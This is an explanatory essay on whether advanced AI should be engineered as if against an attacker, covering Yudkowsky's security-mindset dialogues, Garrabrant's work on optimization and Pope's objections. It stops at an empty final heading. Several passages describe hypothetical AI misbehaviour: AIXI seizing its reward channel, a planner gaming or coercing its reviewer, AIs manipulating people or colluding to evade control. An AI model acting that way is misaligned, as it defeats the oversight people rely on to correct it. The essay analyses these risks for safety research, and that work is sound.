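# Should advanced AI be engineered as if against an attacker? The security-mindset argument and its critics

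## How reliability engineering differs from security engineering

The security-mindset argument is a position in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It claims that a very capable AI system tends to find the rare flaws in whatever judges its work, much as an attacker finds the flaws in a computer network. Supporters, of whom the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best known, conclude that developers should work like security engineers, who plan for the worst input anyone could supply. Reliability engineers plan for random faults, and supporters argue that this approach would miss the dangerous cases. Critics reply that the comparison is misleading because nobody is attacking anything when a company trains an AI model.

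A company might use an AI system, the planner, to write plans, such as a marketing campaign or a change to the controls of a power station. A human reviewer approves or rejects each plan, and the company carries out only the approved ones. In the simplest design, the planner drafts many plans, predicts how the reviewer would rate each, and submits the one it expects to rate highest. That makes it an optimizer, a process that searches many options for one that scores highly on some criterion. An optimizer doesn't need desires or an enemy; a program that tries ten thousand delivery routes and keeps the shortest is an optimizer. The reviewer's approval is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want, which here is a good plan. Some possible plans are edge cases, rare inputs on which a system or a check doesn't behave as its designers intended. For example, a plan might be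 dangerous in a way that only someone trained in a field the reviewer never studied would notice.

### Random faults and measured rates

To assess the reviewer, a reliability engineer would mix a few thousand typical bad plans with good ones and count how many of the bad ones get through. Suppose one in a thousand does. If that is too many, the standard remedy is redundancy, which here means adding a second reviewer and requiring both to approve. If the two err independently, a bad plan now gets through with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Requiring two approvals also rejects more good plans, since either reviewer can be too strict, so engineers often prefer three reviewers and a majority vote. A bad plan then passes only if at least two of the three err, which happens about three times in a million.

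The Space Shuttle relied on redundancy. Fishman, in *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996), described four identical on-board computers running identical software, which voted on every decision and checked one another 250 times a second. A fifth computer stood by in case the other four failed. Spare hardware adds a great deal of safety because parts wear out independently, but four copies of one program contain the same mistakes, so the fifth computer ran different software. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, redundancy's gains against physical wear do not automatically extend to design errors.

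Having separate teams write programs to the same specification, then letting the programs vote, protects less than it would if the programs failed independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson found that each program was extremely reliable individually, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Later experiments replicated the result, with varying shares of common faults, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Backups can also fail together for simpler reasons. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a day in 2012 when Google emailed thousands of employees a new WiFi password for the company buses. The surge of visitors took down the internal password manager, the load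 balancer sent everyone to the backup copy, and the backup failed in the same way.

Nobody attacked Google that day. Two reviewers who took the same training course may likewise miss the same problems, in which case the chance that both miss one is nearer one in a thousand than one in a million. Multiplying their individual miss rates also assumes that the plans they receive aren't selected for their weaknesses, and a search for plans that win approval puts that assumption in doubt.

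To show by testing alone that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, an engineer needs roughly a billion hours of tests, or about 114,000 years on one machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise held that only fairly modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. Schneidewind (1997) was more hopeful in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*. He combined failure predictions with risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing, applied the method to the Shuttle's flight software, and argued that such predictions can raise trust in a critical program. The two positions are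 compatible, because a prediction can raise trust in a program without proving its failure rate.

### An opponent who picks the moment

The best-known image of security engineering comes from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). Most engineers, they wrote, assume that the computer is more or less good and the program is probably fairly bad. They called this programming Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Satan's computer is a machine or network under an enemy's control, which gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who took up the phrase, made the distinction sharper in his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001). He wrote that reliable software has to survive random errors, while secure software has to survive an intelligent attacker who repeatedly tries to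 make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

Anderson and Needham wrote about cryptographic protocols, exchanges of two to five messages that machines use to establish each other's identity. Even protocols this short are hard to get right. A flaw in one published protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had helped design, went unnoticed for seventeen.

Their simplest case is a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to keep paying out at night, while its central computers were busy. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN, wrote it on the card's magnetic strip next to the account number, and gave every cash machine the key, so that the machine could check the PIN without calling head office. But nothing tied the PIN to the account. A criminal with a card-encoding device found that he could replace the account number on his own card with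 somebody else's, type in his own PIN, and take the other customer's money. He taught others to do the same, and at least two criminal trials followed. The bad publicity forced the bank to check every withdrawal online. Encrypting the account number together with the PIN would have prevented the fraud. Interbank standards already called for this, but the bank's system was older than the standards.

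That system would easily have passed a reliability test, because in a million ordinary withdrawals the right people would get the right money. Chance alone could produce the fraud only if a scratch on the strip turned one valid account number into another and left the encrypted PIN untouched. The tiny probability of that accident has no bearing on how often the fraud can happen deliberately, because a man with an encoder can make the same change as often as he likes.

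Anderson and Needham reported that, in surveys of banking systems and utility meters, the great majority of real security failures came from opportunistic exploitation of design and management blunders. One maker of prepaid electricity meters protected the value stored in each token but forgot to protect the tariff code. Customers could therefore obtain tokens priced at a fraction of a cent per unit and keep the meter running almost for ever, without breaking the cipher. Much of security work is not mathematical and consists of finding out what the designers took for granted.

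Security engineering also favors the attacker. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, manages 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, a staff of PhDs and the equivalent of ten million hours. At those rates, Paddy finds about one bug in a year and Brian about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the chance that Brian has already found Paddy's bug is about 1%. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which does not follow from his own rates and understates his case.) Brian does ten thousand times as much testing as Paddy and still loses, because Paddy needs only one bug that Brian has missed. Anderson noted that the defender may overcome this disadvantage if a single fix, such as a better compiler, removes a whole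 class of bugs at once, or if the designers shrink the critical part of the system until somebody can find every bug in it.

*AI safety mindset*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, compares a bridge builder, who needs one design that stands up, with a security engineer, who needs one design against which every available attack fails. This slightly understates the builder's task, since a bridge must also survive every load within some range. But the builder can specify that range beforehand, and the wind, unlike an attacker, won't adapt to the specification. The security engineer's nearest substitute is a threat model, a description of who might attack, with what abilities and for what purpose. *Schneider on Security*, a textbook chapter, puts this step first because a team that designs its defences before identifying its enemies may guard against the wrong ones.

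Reliability and security sometimes call for opposite designs. An electronic door lock that opens when the power fails lets people escape a fire, but it also lets in any thief who can cut the power. *Reliability, security, and AI risk* uses this example to show why a designer who expects an adversary may want the door to stay shut. Similarly, whenever a reviewer misses a deadline, the company with the planner must either let the plan go ahead or make it wait. The two fields also overlap. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Anderson's textbook, defines the discipline as building systems that stay dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance", and reliability engineering also deals with error and mischance.

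### The security mindset and harmless failures

Schneier's *The Security Mindset*, a short essay from March 2008 that did much to popularize the phrase, says that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people can't stop thinking about how to make them fail. Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card on which the buyer could write an address for the company to mail the ants to. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to any address on the card. Similarly, he thought a better use of SmartWater, a liquid that marks valuables as their owner's property, would be to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

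(Schneier would later criticise worst-case thinking, so nobody should read the essay as a licence for unlimited worry.)

Several readers objected the same morning that good engineers think about failure all the time, and one cited Henry Petroski's *To Engineer Is Human*, which had been required reading in his first year. They had a point, and another reader, Pat Cahalan, offered a distinction that seems to correct the original claim. Engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood that softens the ground under a building, while security professionals study failures that someone causes on purpose. Cahalan added that unintelligent failures are often orders of magnitude more likely, so in practice the engineer may be the better person to listen to.

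Within a week, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten added a refinement in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He asked why a misdirected tube of ants should bother anyone, since it does no great harm. He answered that security people dislike even harmless failures, which are odd results that an adversary can cause but that do no direct damage, because a clever adversary can combine several of them into something dangerous.

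Felten's example was donotreply.com. Companies that didn't want replies to their automatic emails often used a made-up return address at that domain, which none of them owned. A man named Faliszek registered it and received the replies, along with bounced messages that contained bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. According to Shostack + Friends (2008), a security blog, he published the most interesting items and took them down on proof of a donation to an animal charity. Felten reasoned that the senders must have known the domain wasn't theirs and must have thought stray replies did no harm. Working out which replies might be dangerous would have protected them only if they were clever enough, whereas refusing to use an address they didn't control would always have protected them. Refusing would have taken almost no effort, since the internet's standards bodies had set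 aside safe dummy names in 1999.

Companies have kept making this mistake. The security researcher Cory Solovewicz bought noreply.us in 2020 and noreply.net in 2024, and internal company data soon began to arrive, according to Fischer (2026), *Falha em e-mails "no-reply" escancara segredos de grandes empresas*. Spam Resource's *No reply not your domain yes problem* (2026) reports that he now receives nearly 700 stray emails a day. The post also describes a similar domain, owned by its writer, that people type into web forms to avoid giving a real address. It points out that a criminal who owned such a domain could request password resets, receive them, and take over accounts on dozens of services. A fake address and a website that never checks addresses are each harmless alone, but together they let a stranger take over the account.

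One of Felten's readers models every failure as a deliberate attack, even when there is no attacker, because a few billion chance events can produce failures harder to anticipate than anything a human would devise. Another reader gave a counterexample, a failure that is a realistic risk only when someone tries to cause it. Some file formats mark the start and end of an attachment with a string of random bytes. The odds that a 32-byte string also appears inside the attachment are effectively zero, so a programmer can reasonably skip checking for it. But if the program builds the string from the machine's serial number and the time of day, someone who knows both can predict the string and plant it in a file, and the odds rise to something like one in a hundred. Truly random bytes would prevent that prediction, and even the predictable string would almost never appear by accident in an honest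 user's file.

### Strict standards without an enemy

Spacecraft engineers fix even very rare faults, though no attacker is trying to trigger them. The Arbital article describes a hypothetical programmer who discovers that a space probe's operating system will crash if seven planets line up, which will not happen during the mission. The article says that NASA's standards would still require the programmer to fix the bug, because the software is simply not supposed to crash. Arbital made up this example, but the records of actual projects fit the attitude it describes. Fishman counted 17 errors in the last eleven versions of the Shuttle software, where commercial programs of similar complexity would have had about 5,000. The last three versions, of 420,000 lines each, had one error each, or roughly 0.002 per thousand lines. Holzmann's *Software Safety*, a set of slides from NASA's Jet Propulsion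 Laboratory, gives 0.1 to 1 error per thousand lines as what remains after a great development process. Fishman's count includes only the errors that had been found.

Such quality takes a lot of work. Cook, reporting an interview with Hans-Joachim Popp of the German aerospace centre DLR, gives an average of twelve lines of test code for every line of flight code. A junior developer writes the code, a senior one reviews it critically, and the pace is about 0.6 lines an hour.

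Spacecraft engineers are this strict because failure is serious and they get no second try. A company that sells a word processor can fix a bug after a customer complains, but nobody can go out to repair a probe near Jupiter. Even a rare crash matters to these engineers, because a crash under any input means that the design is wrong somewhere, and the same flaw may next cause a failure under more ordinary conditions. A spacecraft engineer who learned that the reviewer would wrongly approve one strange plan would therefore want the problem dealt with, even if the planner had never written anything like that plan and had no reason to.

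## The case for treating a capable optimizer like an attacker

Yudkowsky would hold advanced AI to standards at least as strict as a spacecraft's, for the additional reason that a capable system searches, and a search can reach inputs that chance would never produce. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published his main statement of the argument, a fictional dialogue called *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. In it, Coral, a computer security professional, talks to Amber, a philanthropist. Amber doesn't see why keeping intruders out of a computer should be a different problem from stopping it from crashing, since programmers want to prevent both.

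### Rare inputs and the search for them

Coral asks Amber to imagine a system that takes in one kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, at a time. It has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the system do something its designers never intended. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only one input in 10²³⁰⁰. If a billion random inputs arrive every second, the first bad one will take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to turn up. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so random testing would almost certainly never find the flaw.

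An attacker who tried inputs at random would do no better. Attackers succeed because they know something about the system, or because it leaks information that narrows the choice. The Arbital article on the AI safety mindset, which Yudkowsky edited with others, gives the example of a builder who protects a 20-character password with a fortress, a room that takes twelve keys to open, and a mathematical proof that the program only outputs "Yep" or "Nope". If the password is all lowercase letters, there are 26²⁰ possibilities, or about 2 × 10²⁸. But the program compares each guess with the password one letter at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. An attacker who can measure the delay needs at most 26 guesses per letter, or 520 for the whole password. In practice the attacker needs many times that, because each guess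 has to be repeated to average out the noise. The article also mentions a real timing attack from 2003, more complicated than this one, against web servers that used SSL encryption.

So the rarity of a system's flaws protects it from inputs unrelated to those flaws, but protects it much less once something steers a search towards them.

Amber concludes that the programmer faces an adversary who may be smarter than the programmer. Coral calls this almost right: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Strong selection for one outcome can push a system into states its designers never imagined, whether or not anybody wishes them harm. Coral adds that the smarter side doesn't always win, because if a system has no bad states, even a much cleverer opponent can't find one.

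A one-page plan is a few kilobytes of text, so the planner from the earlier example chooses among at least as many possibilities as Coral's system does. If the planner finds a harmful plan that would earn a higher rating than every good one, it submits that plan without intending any harm.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, made the argument without an attacker in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). His first example uses random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A number picked blindly exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts the numbers below −4.) If someone instead picks the largest number in a set, the chance that it exceeds 4 grows with the size of the set, even though the bell curve stays the same: about 3% for a thousand numbers, about 96% for a hundred thousand, and practically 100% for a million.

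Garrabrant's second example concerns small errors in the target. Among ten random numbers between 0 and 1, the one farthest from 0.499 is almost as likely to lie near 0 as near 1, and choosing the one farthest from 0.501 gives nearly the same result. Among ten thousand, the one farthest from 0.499 will be very close to 1 and the one farthest from 0.501 very close to 0, with about one exception in a billion. Similarly, a tiny mistake in what the reviewer values could be harmless when the planner compares ten drafts but reverse the choice when it compares ten thousand. However, Garrabrant chose a target where a tiny shift can reverse the result, and many mistakes in a reviewer's standards won't have that effect. How selection affects a score that mostly tracks the real goal is a separate mathematical question, usually discussed as Goodhart's law.

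Garrabrant accepts probabilistic evidence in some cases, and gives an example from mathematics. The number 82,000 uses only 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. When he wrote, nobody had proved that no larger number does the same in every base from 2 to 6, but a rough estimate of the odds makes one extremely unlikely. He would rather stake the world on that estimate than accept a 1% chance of destroying it. He thinks AI is different because optimization there selects for the exceptions and turns small errors into large ones. One reader objected that the example works against him, since such a number either exists or doesn't, and no superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) can change that. The reader is right about the number, and Coral says much the same about a system with no bad states. A search finds flaws that already exist, so the argument applies only to systems that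 have them.

### The premises

The argument rests on five premises:

1. Every practical check on an AI system, whether a human reviewer or an automated score, passes some harmful outputs. This is empirical.
2. Those outputs are so rare in ordinary use that random testing seldom or never meets them. This is empirical too, and it varies from one check to another.
3. If harmful outputs can score at least as well as good ones, and something leads the search towards them, then strong selection for high scores will reach them far more often than chance does. The link between selection and extreme scores is mathematical. Whether the two conditions hold for a given system is empirical.
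4. Advanced AI systems will search that hard, and the checks that people rely on will be among the things they search against. This is an empirical prediction, and it depends partly on how developers build the systems.
5. Some of the outputs that get through will do damage that nobody can repair. This is also empirical.

If all five hold, a good record under ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how the system will behave once the search becomes stronger. Developers would then do better to remove the assumptions that safety depends on than to estimate how often they fail.

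The prediction that AI systems will search hard for ways around their own checks is much more open to dispute than the claim that human reviewers sometimes approve bad plans, which few would deny. In 2017 Yudkowsky supported the prediction mainly with thought experiments. The central one on Arbital is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI chooses whatever actions it expects to bring the most reward through a special input channel. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the channel and so train it to behave as they liked. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking the channel away from them. According to the article, this would not be a malfunction, because AIXI is defined to seize the channel as soon as it sees an opportunity.

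The other thought experiment comes from a talk by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. He suggested that an AI whose goal was to improve the compression of its sensory data would be motivated to do science and make art. A law of nature does compress many observations into a few symbols, but the AI could do far better by building a device that encrypts an endless string of zeros and later reveals the key. The encrypted string looks like incompressible noise until the key arrives, and then it compresses to almost nothing.

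Yudkowsky and his co-editors draw a general lesson from such cases. Anyone who says that a criterion will produce a certain result is also claiming, usually without noticing, that every other possible result scores lower, including an enormous number they have never considered. The lesson is sound, but it concerns only which result scores highest. Both thought experiments assume an ideal maximizer, which always finds that result. A real system has limited computing power, so it may miss that result and produce science and art instead.

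### Ordinary paranoia and the deeper habit

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining particular attacks and blocking each of them. The harder one is asking which assumptions a system's safety depends on and redesigning the system to need fewer. He says this division is his own, not Schneier's, but he thinks working security people have the harder skill, and he cites Felten's advice never to use a return address you don't control, however harmless the stray replies seem.

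The main example in MIRI's dialogue is the file in which a computer keeps its users' passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia expects someone to try to read the file, so he puts it in a specially protected part of the disk. He is assuming that nobody can read that part of the disk. But the special code that guards it may have more bugs than the rest, since it runs less often, and an attacker may be able to read the disk without going through that code.

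Amber suggests encrypting the file. Coral replies that this just moves the problem, because a computer that can decrypt the file must have the key stored somewhere, and an intruder may steal that as well. Amber points out that the intruder now has to steal two things. Coral asks why she doesn't use seven keys in seven hiding places, and Amber admits that this sounds silly but can't say why. The extra keys add little because the seven thefts aren't independent. An intruder who has read the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk. The same lack of independence undermines adding a second reviewer with the same training. The extra hiding places also make the system more complicated, and the code that hides the keys may contain the bug that lets the intruder in.

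The better solution is to store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the file gets only hashes, and typing a hash into the login box doesn't work. But a thief can hash millions of common passwords beforehand and look for matches. To prevent this, the computer stores a random string for each user, called a salt, and adds it to the password before hashing. In Arbital's example, the salt is "Q4bL" and the user's poor password is "rainbow", so the computer stores "Q4bL" and the hash of "Q4bLrainbow". The thief's precomputed list won't include that hash. The thief can still guess "rainbow" for this user, but has to repeat the work for every other user.

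A system that hashes its passwords can still be broken into. A user may choose "password", a program may read what the user types while it is still in memory, or somebody may one day find a way to reverse the hash function. Coral would therefore also protect the password file as a second line of defence, though the system's safety no longer depends on the file staying secret. Coral also favours checking for bad passwords, and objects only to a programmer who puts all his effort into such checks and thinks the work is done.

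Cryptographers learned that adding precautions can weaken a system. Arbital cites Enigma, the German cipher machine, which scrambled letters by passing them through a series of wheels. In 1926 its makers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. This seemed to double the scrambling, but it also meant the machine could never encode a letter as itself, which greatly helped codebreakers.

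With ordinary paranoia, the company would list the tricks the planner might use in a bad plan, such as hiding a dangerous step in an appendix, and train the reviewer to spot them. The deeper habit is to notice that this relies on the reviewer recognizing a harmful plan, and to look for an arrangement that stays safe when the reviewer doesn't. If the planner writes marketing campaigns, for instance, the company can make sure that nothing in an approved campaign can reach the controls of a power station, so that the power supply stays safe even if the reviewer misses a trick aimed at it.

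Amber doubts that these are two skills and suspects that the second is a cleverer version of the first. Coral concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. Yudkowsky's argument is weaker when he has Coral say that people without the deeper skill always fail to secure complex systems, and that many people may be unable to learn it. He supports these claims with general observations, such as criminals taking over internet-connected light bulbs, and his only test for the skill is the judgement of others who have it. The password example doesn't depend on these claims, because any programmer can use hashing, including one who would never have thought of it.

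### One design against every attack

Arbital's comparison of the bridge builder with the security engineer can also be written in logical symbols, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The builder has to establish ∃d Stands(d), where d is a design. The security engineer has to establish ∃d ∀a Fails(a, d), where a is an attack. Logicians call the first form Σ₁ and the second Σ₂. One working example proves the builder's Σ₁ statement, but no number of failed attacks proves the engineer's Σ₂ statement, since the next attack may succeed. The security engineer therefore has a harder time both succeeding and knowing that he has succeeded. For the company, the statement would be that there is a reviewer such that every plan the reviewer approves is acceptable.

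Arbital offers this only as a metaphor. Logicians use these labels for statements about infinitely many numbers, and a "for every" that covers a finite list doesn't move a statement up the scale. Coral's system has a finite list of inputs, so someone could in principle try them all, but 10²⁴⁰⁰ is too many to try in practice, and the comparison conveys that well enough. The article also narrows "every attack" to the attacks an opponent can think of, so the task grows with the opponent's ability.

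Building a system to survive every attack takes longer and limits what the system can do. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries at prices they work out themselves. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to address security after the prototype works. When Amber worries that somebody might trick the drones into giving money away, he answers that nobody will program them to do that. Coral tells her that a company can't add security later. Every part an attacker can reach is a liability, as is every part it interacts with, so engineers have to build all of them robustly from the start. Coral guesses that a new kind of system will need at least 50% more development time or two more years, whichever is less, and calls even that very optimistic. She estimates that OpenBSD, an operating system whose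 developers treat every crash as a security hole, can do less than a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers can't check more code to that standard. In *Security Mindset*, a security practitioner writing as elspood, who has attacked and defended computer systems since 2000, applies the same lesson to AI, arguing that a system won't withstand a particular failure unless someone designed it to.

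Coral doesn't recommend this expense for everything. Fixing bugs as they appear is sensible for a program that has few users and no internet connection, handles no money or valuable data, and can't hurt anyone. Most companies that use AI to write marketing copy would come close to that description. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise about irreparable damage. Without it, following the argument would often mean spending more on safety than the harm could cost.

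The sequel's title refers to Yudkowsky's view of half measures. If the odds against a secure product are a million to one, advice that makes success five times as likely only improves them to 200,000 to one, and the chance of success still rounds to zero. For a project that starts with a 15% chance, similar advice might be well worth having. Yudkowsky made up these figures, and the dispute over AI is largely about how likely developers are to succeed to begin with.

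### Designs that don't depend on winning

Yudkowsky's first design advice is to allow only listed actions instead of forbidding listed ones. He once discussed with someone the worry that an AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) might improve itself overnight while nobody was watching. The other person thought it unlikely that an AI would gain power so fast. Yudkowsky replied that designers shouldn't have to guess the speed. The system should measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked the results. It should also wait for permission before using any new ability. When approval is required, a plan waits if the operator is asleep or misses a deadline, so safety doesn't depend on someone being awake and quick enough to stop a disaster.

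The reviewer is already a kind of permission system, since the company does nothing without the reviewer's approval. But the planner can shape each plan to please the reviewer before asking. It has no such influence over a list of permitted actions that engineers wrote before the search began. However, such a list shuts out useful plans that nobody foresaw, and several permitted actions may still do harm in combination.

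A second piece of advice in the Arbital article is the Omni Test. An AI fails it if it would hurt people, or want to defeat other safety measures, once it knew everything and could do anything. Designers whose AI fails have built the wrong AI, even if it is currently too weak to do damage. AIXI clearly fails. So would a planner whose only goal was a high rating, since with unlimited power it could force the reviewer to give one. Nobody can actually run the test, and it is easiest to apply to a design whose goal is written down. Developers train today's AI systems on examples and can't look up what goal, if any, has resulted.

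The third rule, which appears in both texts, is never to run a search that will hurt you if it finds something. Suppose the company notices that some highly rated plans are deceptive, and adds filters until its tests turn up only honest ones. Its computers are still searching for whatever the reviewer will rate highest, so the company is safe only while the filters catch every trick. Yudkowsky considers this a foolish use of computing power even if everyone expects the search to find nothing, and he would have the company search for something else. His rule still allows testing, because a team that looks for plans able to fool the reviewer, only so that engineers can read them, gains from every one it finds. The rule gives less guidance on what the planner should search for instead, which is a large part of the problem AI safety researchers are trying to solve.

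Arbital recommends against trying to outwit a hostile superintelligence, though the argument's talk of attackers can easily suggest such a plan. Extending a remark of Schneier's about two kinds of cryptography, it distinguishes security that stops your little brother from reading your files, security that stops major governments, and security that stops superintelligences from getting what they want. It calls the last kind unobtainable, and adds that anyone who did have it would find it very hard to know. Human brains are complicated and have no security guarantees, so an AI that can talk to people can probably manipulate them. Arbital is just as doubtful about using several AIs to control one another, since they may find ways to cooperate.

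The first line of defence should therefore be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone or get around its other safeguards. Concrete walls may be worth having as a second line in case the first is flawed. On this view, security engineering is mainly useful at the design stage, when developers look for ways their own specification could produce an adversary. Critics have asked whether the argument combines a weak claim, that optimizers exploit flaws in their targets, with a much stronger one, that training may produce an AI with hostile aims of its own.

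Yudkowsky still uses the comparison. In "A Cursed Problem", Chapter 10 of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, draw lessons about superintelligence from computer security, space probes and the Chernobyl disaster. The lesson from security is that an attacker with enough time and resources will find the one case in billions that breaks a system, so the system has to hold up far outside normal conditions. They use Chernobyl to illustrate the danger of fast processes, narrow safety margins and feedback loops, and space probes to illustrate problems that allow no repairs after launch.

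In the 2017 dialogues, Yudkowsky used computer security mainly to explain how people should design such systems. In the 2025 book, he and Soares use it as evidence that nobody now has the skill to do so, and they call for an international ban on building superintelligence. The Arbital article already pointed in that direction. In its hypothetical example, someone wants an operating system that nobody could hack for a century, with the fate of the world depending on it, and a security professional replies, "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that."

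## The case that training an AI involves no attacker

Quintin Pope works on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. He agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody should build an AI with hostile aims and then try to contain it. But he thinks hostile aims are much easier to avoid than Yudkowsky believes, and that computer security is a poor guide to how hard avoiding them will be. Pope wrote *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) in reply to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had called the end of humanity nearly certain. Pope put the chance at about 5%. Yudkowsky responded that Pope should have answered his written work instead of a podcast for beginners.

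### Whether machine learning resembles security

Pope points out that most fields aren't like computer security and that most people find the security mindset strange. He argues that if it helped with a wide range of problems, many more people would have acquired it. This argument is weak by itself, because a skill can be rare and still be the right one for a particular problem, as reading X-rays is for diagnosing broken ribs.

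His evidence about machine learning is stronger. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, is a stack of layers made of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers and lose little performance. They can record how the numbers change when a network learns a task, then combine several sets of changes to get a network that is good at several tasks. They can also join parts of different networks without retraining. Doubling the size of a network usually works, whereas doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tank may well blow up the rocket. In cryptography, too, a single change can ruin a design. If a system hashed the password "rainbow" first and attached the salt "Q4bL" afterwards, a thief's list of precomputed hashes would be nearly as useful as if there were no salt.

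One reader answered that rockets probably have many modular parts too, and that truly random changes would ruin a network. A larger gap in Pope's argument is that researchers who swap two layers and find little drop in performance are measuring the average on ordinary inputs. A network could pass that test and still misbehave on one input in 10²³⁰⁰, like the system in MIRI's dialogue. Pope's examples show that networks tolerate careless construction, but they are weak evidence about rare flaws.

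The examples count more against Yudkowsky's forecasts. He once assumed that generative adversarial networks, a way of training AI to produce images, couldn't have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they did, in less than a day. A commenter agreed but added that these networks are finicky, and that other people may have tried similar ideas, failed, and published nothing. One wrong guess is a reason to distrust odds that Yudkowsky carried over from security, such as his million to one against a safe product, though it doesn't prove much.

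Optimists have continued to object to arguments by analogy. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. Yudkowsky himself warned in 2008 that two things which share one property needn't share another, when he mocked people who expected neural networks to think because brains do. But his main argument is about what a strong search does to a flawed check, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with hackers.

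Pope also doubts that people who are good at breaking ciphers would be good at judging AI methods. A codebreaker knows when he has read the message, but alignment researchers seldom agree that anything has broken. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize human happiness and find it rewarding. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he says Yudkowsky's objection depends on untested beliefs about what training produces. In another case, someone constructed a 16-dimensional example in which gradient descent, the standard training procedure, produced a self-reinforcing pattern that hijacked the search. When Ulisse Mini raised the number of dimensions to 1,000, the results were very different and weakly suggested that such patterns become rarer. Readers still disagreed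 about what either result meant. Pope is right that alignment research differs from codebreaking in this way. But people who can't tell when a method has failed will also have trouble knowing that it works 99% of the time, and that difficulty matters for his later argument.

### Whether training searches for flaws

To train the planner, the company could have it write plans, let the reviewer rate them, and use gradient descent to adjust the network's numbers a little at a time to make highly rated plans more likely. Pope's central point is that no intelligence in this process is looking for holes in the company's safety measures. A burglar who finds the front door locked tries the windows because he wants to get in, but gradient descent is a calculation and has no such goal.

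A commenter replied that security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system is "thinking back", and that artificial intelligence surely does too. Pope answered that the laws governing training don't think back. He granted that a misaligned AI, one with the wrong goals, would, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. His post had made the same concession, but added that "the misaligned AI does not reach out from the space of possible failures" to spoil the work of people who haven't yet built it. Another reader observed that a process that doesn't think back can still produce a mind that does.

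The first commenter agreed with Pope that training involves no intent to trick anyone, but pointed out that it is a search through possible programs for one that scores well. On this view, most combinations of scoring rule and training data that produce a capable AI give it the wrong goals, so developers need the security mindset to choose among them. Pope thinks the prospects are much better, because developers first train language models on huge amounts of ordinary text. He cited research on RoBERTa, a language model that at first learned crude shortcuts from a small set of examples. With more of this early training, it generalized from grammar instead. This is evidence that training can favour the intended lesson over a shortcut, although it is much easier to check whether a model has learned grammar than whether it has learned good values.

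Selection can have unwelcome results even when it has no mind. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, a 2024 post written to persuade sceptics like Pope, describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects for having few adults. The post quotes an account in which the insects ate eggs and larvae instead of restraining their breeding. But it also quotes Wade's paper, which reports that some groups became more cannibalistic while others developed more slowly or became less fertile. The groups came to have fewer adults in several ways, and lower fertility is fairly close to the restraint that an optimist would have hoped for.

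Pope is therefore right that training involves no attacker, but Yudkowsky's argument never required one. It depends on whether the planner tries plans that the reviewer wrongly rates highly, because gradient descent strengthens whatever produced them. Pope advises against rewarding an AI for bad actions, though he admits this isn't easy to avoid. He draws a comparison with ice cream, which people come to like by eating it and finding it rewarding. One commenter replied that an AI might encounter its equivalent of ice cream only after training, in a world very different from the one it learned in.

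### Whether a false assumption creates an adversary

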